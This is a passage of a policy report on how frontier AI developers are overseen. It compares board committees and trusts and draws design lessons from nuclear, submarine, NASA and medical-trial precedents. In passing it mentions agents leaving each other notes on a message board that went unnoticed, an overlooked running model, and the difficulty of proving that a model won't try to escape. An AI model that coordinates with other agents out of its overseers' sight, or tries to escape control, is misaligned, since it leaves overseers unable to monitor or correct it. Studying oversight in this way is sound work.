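Other leading developers disclose less about independent oversight. The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) published in 2025 mostly describe decisions by management. Under these frameworks, internal councils review Google DeepMind's response to dangerous capabilities, a leadership team at Meta makes the decision on a model, and xAI assigns particular risks to members of staff. These people may be better informed than outside directors, but they work for the company whose decisions they review. All three developers also belong to companies that their founders control, so a board that objected to a release would have to confront the founders, who hold the most votes.

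### The two bodies compared

The table covers OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust, not the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What must people tell it? | The chair gets what the PBC's directors get. **Not public:** any rule for reporting incidents directly to the committee | Advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. **Not public in early October 2026:** the trust agreement |
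| What may it decide? | It can require safeguards and halt releases, even within the risk thresholds. **Not public:** the full scope of its approval right | It elects and removes a majority of directors and advises leaders. It does not manage the company or set strategy |
| When does it act? | Before releases. **Not public:** whether any incident requires it to meet at other times, and the details of the two delays it requested | When it elects or removes a director, receives notice of a major action or gives advice |
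| Who carries out its decision? | OpenAI's management. The nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors, and California can go to court over the agreement. **Not public:** the contract behind the approval right | The trust fills its board seats itself. For anything else it depends on directors and then on management |

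## Which design features prevent these failures

Several entries in that comparison are marked "not public", including how OpenAI's committee would hear about an incident between releases. Other hazardous industries have also had to decide how overseers learn of incidents, and some have used the same methods for decades.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks whether the company's risk management works. The team reports to the board, not to senior management. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers need one too. None of the leading developers seemed to have one at the time.

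Internal audit helps facts reach the overseer. Suppose management tells a safety committee that a model passed its hacking tests. An auditor could find out who chose the tests, whether the people who interpreted the results had also built the model, and whether any tests ran without monitoring, and then tell the committee how far to trust the report. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview staff to see whether a developer follows its safety framework in substance or only meets its formal requirements.

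Studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. In 2002, auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom found billions of dollars of misreported costs and told the board's audit committee, although the finance chief had asked them to postpone their work. But at the bank Wells Fargo, auditors rated the controls on sales practices as effective during years when employees were opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

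Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks. Executives may find auditors annoying, and an audit might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months. Management often gains informal influence over auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), covers practical questions such as how much auditors should see and how often they should audit. A yearly audit would probably miss a danger that lasts 12 days, but it could reveal months beforehand that nobody is monitoring a whole class of tests.

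### Protected reporting by staff

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator asked NASA to run a confidential reporting system because pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, so staff clearly will report their own mistakes to somebody they trust. It is much less clear how many accidents this has prevented, because better radar and cockpit warnings arrived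 in the same decades.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has barred AI developers from punishing some staff for reporting certain dangers internally or to the authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. All three state laws on frontier AI protect whistleblowers, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

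SB 53 would probably not have helped with the message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that there is a specific danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Someone who sees agents leaving each other notes is unlikely to believe yet that they pose such a danger. A report could also take three months to reach a director if it is held for the quarterly summary.

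A channel for small oddities would need a lower threshold for reports. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for worried staff, since auditors don't answer to management and sensitive information would stay inside the company. Auditors and reporting channels both give the board a second route for information. This second route helps most when it doesn't depend on the same people as the first (see the earlier relay calculation).

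Running a channel for staff concerns takes few resources, though someone has to separate warnings from grievances. These channels usually fail because nobody is required to respond to the warnings. At OpenAI, for example, employees' emails about poor monitoring reached top executives, but the employees say nothing changed.

### Inspectors who work on the site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978 and extended the practice after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. These resident inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant, read its records and question its staff. They can notice problems the operator has missed and report them without going through its managers.

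Resident inspectors did not prevent a near disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water.

There had been signs for years. Rust and dried acid clogged air filters so quickly that staff changed them every day or two instead of every month. The inspectors knew about some of this, but nobody connected it with the reactor's lid. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse well run, which gave people less reason to look for a serious explanation.

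The NRC could have found the hole sooner. In 2001 it asked plants of this type to inspect for cracks by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to wait until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy money had heavily influenced the decision to wait, and that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a problem before it would close a plant.

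FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, so bad faith was part of the failure. But regulators put inspectors on the site so that they don't have to rely on the operator's word.

The evidence for inspection in general is better. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied companies that California's workplace safety agency had randomly picked for inspection. Their injuries fell by about 9 per cent compared with those at similar companies that were eligible but not picked.

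Who chooses and pays the inspector matters too. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

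Inspectors who work alongside the people they inspect may come to share their outlook. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. One New York Fed employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant. Moving inspectors protects their independence, but the NRC loses some of what they have learned about the plant.

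### A duty to prove safety before going ahead

The US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Shipyard workers had used ultrasound, then a new method, to test 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints of this kind, and 14 per cent of those tested were substandard. But the workers were told to test only as many as they could without delaying the ship, so most of the joints had not been tested this way when it sailed.

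Later that year the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme covering the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it surface if it floods. Before a submarine may dive without restrictions, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence" that these parts meet their specifications, meaning records of measurements or tests that others can verify. If the evidence is missing, the submarine does not get its certificate, even if every engineer believes the part is sound. A late or forgotten decision therefore leaves the submarine in port. By contrast, on the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

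Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. It has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. The only one it has lost since 1963, Scorpion in 1968, was not certified.

The comparison is a bit too kind to the programme, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats or happened during the world wars. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. One of the three sank after a battery explosion and another after a collision, and SUBSAFE isn't meant to prevent either. That leaves only Thresher, a single loss of the relevant kind in 18 years. If losses had continued at that rate, the Navy would have expected about 3.5 more in the next 63 years, and the chance of having none would have been

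e^(−3.5) ≈ 0.03.

So luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but a rate that rests on one accident is very uncertain. Submarines also improved in other ways. Britain's Royal Navy, which has a smaller fleet and its own safety arrangements, has lost no submarine at sea since 1951.

The programme also depends on honest records. Over about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry that supplied steel for submarine hulls falsified strength test results for a large share of its castings. Investigators caught her only in 2017. She suggested that she had sometimes done so because she thought it "stupid" of the Navy to require a test at −100°F. None of the affected submarines sank, but the Navy had to spend time and money checking them.

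An AI developer could not copy SUBSAFE directly. Engineers can measure whether a pipe joint is sound, but there is no agreed measurement that proves a model won't try to escape. A developer that demanded such proof might have to stop all its work, or else its staff would learn to accept weak evidence. The Navy avoided much of this difficulty by keeping SUBSAFE narrow. A developer could likewise demand proof only of what its staff can verify today, such as that a test environment is isolated and covered by monitors. OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 would have failed both checks.

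### A separate technical authority

The Columbia investigators found that managers of the shuttle programme had to meet its budget and schedule but could also waive its technical requirements. The investigators recommended a separate technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

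This makes it clear who is responsible for certain decisions. It also makes normalisation harder, because the people who want to launch can no longer raise the limit on acceptable damage themselves.

NASA created an authority of this kind in 2005 under its chief engineer. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon reorganised it and gave much of the responsibility to engineering staff at NASA's centres. These engineers were closer to the work and still outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, but the arrangement was less independent than the investigators had proposed.

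It had an early test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next launch because they worried that more foam would break off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials accepted that the crew would have this refuge. The shuttle returned safely. Griffin had heard the objections directly and had to explain why he disagreed, whereas before the losses of Challenger and Columbia, engineers' worries had weakened as they were passed up through management.

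The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this proves little. It had failed on two of its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights even if NASA had changed nothing:

(111 / 113)^22 ≈ 0.68.

At an AI developer, a small group of engineers could control the rules for isolating dangerous tests, and product teams would have to ask them for any exception. The company would have to take some of its best engineers away from building models, and their judgement might become less reliable if they spent too long away from that work.

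### Work that stops unless someone approves it

Medical researchers often decide in advance what would make them stop an experiment. Large trials usually have an independent committee that sees interim results hidden from the doctors treating the patients. In 2002, the committee for a US trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women recommended ending it about three years early because breast cancer had crossed a limit the researchers had set beforehand. The committee received the data directly, and its members did not have to agree on a limit while arguing about the results.

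A trigger like this helps overseers recognise that a matter is their responsibility and decide in time. But someone also has to settle what happens when they don't answer. Suppose a committee has to review 100 internal tests a year, two of which are dangerous. Suppose also that it decides in time on 70 per cent of the tests and always stops a dangerous one when it does decide.

| If the committee has not answered | Dangerous tests that go ahead each year | Harmless tests that wait each year |
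|---|---|---|
| The test goes ahead | 0.6 | 0 |
| The test waits | 0 | 29.4 |

Waiting is the better default if letting a dangerous test go ahead does more than 49 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one (29.4 / 0.6). That seems likely for a test of a model's hacking ability, but not for a routine test of its arithmetic. A developer therefore needs a fairly short list of work that stops by default. Otherwise, its staff will spend a lot of time waiting and start looking for ways around the committee.

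Triggers also fail when the people they bind can change or waive them. NASA waived its launch constraint on the O-rings six times, and the NRC extended its own deadline at Davis-Besse. OpenAI itself decides which alerts are severe enough to activate its new pause rule. An overseer would have more protection if loosening a trigger required the overseer's consent and was not allowed during an incident.

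### Staff and money for the committee

Part-time directors can't do much with a 400-page incident log unless somebody reads it for them. OpenAI could look to the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an example of a small oversight body with its own staff. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members and roughly 100 staff, including engineers who work at some of the sites. It cannot give the department orders, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each of its recommendations.

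Even a well-staffed body can lose access to information. In 2018 an Energy Department order restricted what information its staff could give the board. Congress passed a law the next year reaffirming the board's right to see what it needed. A committee inside a company couldn't rely on Congress to restore its access, so it needs a right of access in a contract that somebody outside the company can enforce.

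Researchers don't seem to have compared similar oversight bodies with and without their own staff, so the case for this feature comes mainly from reasoning and examples. Providing staff should be cheap, though. US law already requires listed companies to pay for any advisers their audit committee needs, and OpenAI's agreements seem to entitle the SSC to reasonable staff at the company's expense. However, employees on loan from the company may soften their criticism of managers who will later decide on their promotion. The committee could avoid some of this by hiring its own staff for fixed terms.

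### Rehearsing an intervention

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the decision last. A board can prepare for such decisions by rehearsing them once a year. Directors might practise halting a release on a Friday evening, working out who can actually cut off access to the model, who will speak to the staff and what they will say. To dismiss a chief executive, they also need a draft explanation checked by a lawyer and a successor who has agreed to serve.

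Some evidence from surgery suggests that teams do better after practising how to challenge one another. Neily and colleagues (2010) compared US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams in briefings and speaking up with hospitals that had not yet done the training. Deaths fell by 18 per cent in the 74 trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the other 34. But surgical teams use this training every day, while a board may dismiss a chief executive once in a decade, and nobody has tested whether rehearsal helps a board do so.

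A rehearsal takes a few hours, and its main risk is that the chief executive hears about it and suspects a plot. The board can reduce that risk by holding rehearsals routinely, since any company needs a plan in case its chief executive falls ill. A rehearsal may also reveal gaps that have nothing to do with personalities. One in the spring of 2026 might have shown OpenAI that it could overlook a running model, as it did that July.

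### When another check makes things worse

A developer that adopted all these features would not necessarily get the full benefit of each. In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra protection can backfire. Guards may relax because they assume others are watching, as in the earlier example of two reviewers who together catch less than one would alone. Each added guard is also another person who might help an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

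Executives at an AI developer might shorten the company's own tests because outside evaluators are now testing the models too. Each evaluator with access to unreleased models also adds an account that a thief could use.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found too little evidence to conclude that two checks led to fewer errors than one. The nurses often check together, so the second nurse tends to see what the first one expects.

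Giving each checker a different question could limit this. Auditors could examine whether the company's process works, evaluators could test the model, and the committee could decide what to do. Schuett recommends that checkers share information and submit joint reports where appropriate, because a board that receives too many separate reports may tire of them and still miss a gap. But a joint report can hide a disagreement between checkers, which may be the most useful thing for the board to know. The checkers should probably coordinate what they examine but write their conclusions separately.

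### Proposals to put evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to bring in outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such evaluators among five principles for a new law. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how much AI may speed up its own improvement, and slower development.

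Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its assessments. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

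Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It added that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, which is sensible. But Anthropic still picks its own evaluators, and in the Gujarat experiment the auditors became more honest after the plants lost the power to choose and pay them.

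OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, with the narrower access described earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but wrote that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI says the arrangement meets a different commitment, under an accord between developers and the White House.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three bills before Congress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to independent organisations.

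Testing models before internal use would close an important gap. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a requirement to test before release might not have covered it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the bill would also impose fines and let states pass stricter laws.

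None of this is law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December and had been asking experts for comments on the text, according to Targeted News Service. If it passed, the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in less time than that, within the 16 months before the draft appeared.

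In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning that competition. This objection applies much more to voluntary arrangements than to the SAFE AI Act, under which the government would employ the evaluators.

A government scheme could fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a related plan, requiring models to be tested before release, would be effective only if the government's testing agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute adds that with only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

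*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Even wide access may not be enough to prevent a failure, since the inspectors at Davis-Besse had it and saw some of the signs. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 would have needed to see the security alert, recognise that agents sharing a message board was serious, and know whom to call. Under the SAFE AI Act's approach, the evaluator would at least have had an employer with the power to stop the test.

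### Ranking the features by evidence

The table lists the features with the strongest evidence first. The strongest evidence comes from studies that measured harm and compared similar organisations with and without a feature. The order is a poor guide to which feature matters most. A staffed committee is last because nobody has studied it properly, but several of the other features would achieve little if the committee had no staff to read the reports.

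| Feature | Step it repairs | Best evidence from elsewhere | Evidence from AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors whom the company neither chooses nor pays | Noticing the fact and passing it on | Randomised studies of workplace inspections and pollution audits | None; developers still choose their evaluators |
| Duty to prove safety | Deciding in time | No certified US submarine lost since 1963 | None |
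| Triggers fixed in advance | Recognising the matter and deciding in time | Long use in medical trials | OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, partly because of a threshold |
| Protected reporting by staff | Passing the fact on | Pilots use it heavily; its effect on accidents is unclear | Warnings reached OpenAI's executives with little visible result |
| Internal audit | Passing the fact on | Correlations across companies, and cases that point both ways | None |
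| Separate technical authority | Recognising the matter | One well-documented objection at NASA, which Griffin overruled | None |
| Rehearsed intervention | Carrying out the decision | A study of surgical teams, whose work is very different | One unprepared dismissal, which failed |
| Staff and budget for the committee | Noticing the fact and understanding it | Examples such as the nuclear weapons safety board | None |

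Some of these rankings are debatable. SUBSAFE ranks above fixed triggers because the Navy can count lost submarines, whereas medical trials mainly show that committees can use triggers. Someone who gives more weight to how few submarine losses there are to count might reverse the two.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from AI developers, and the little that does is a few episodes that the companies mostly described themselves. There are only about five leading developers, too few to repeat the Gujarat experiment's comparison of hundreds of companies. But each developer runs many internal tests. It could let an outsider pick some at random for independent review, then count how many problems the reviewers found that its own staff had missed.
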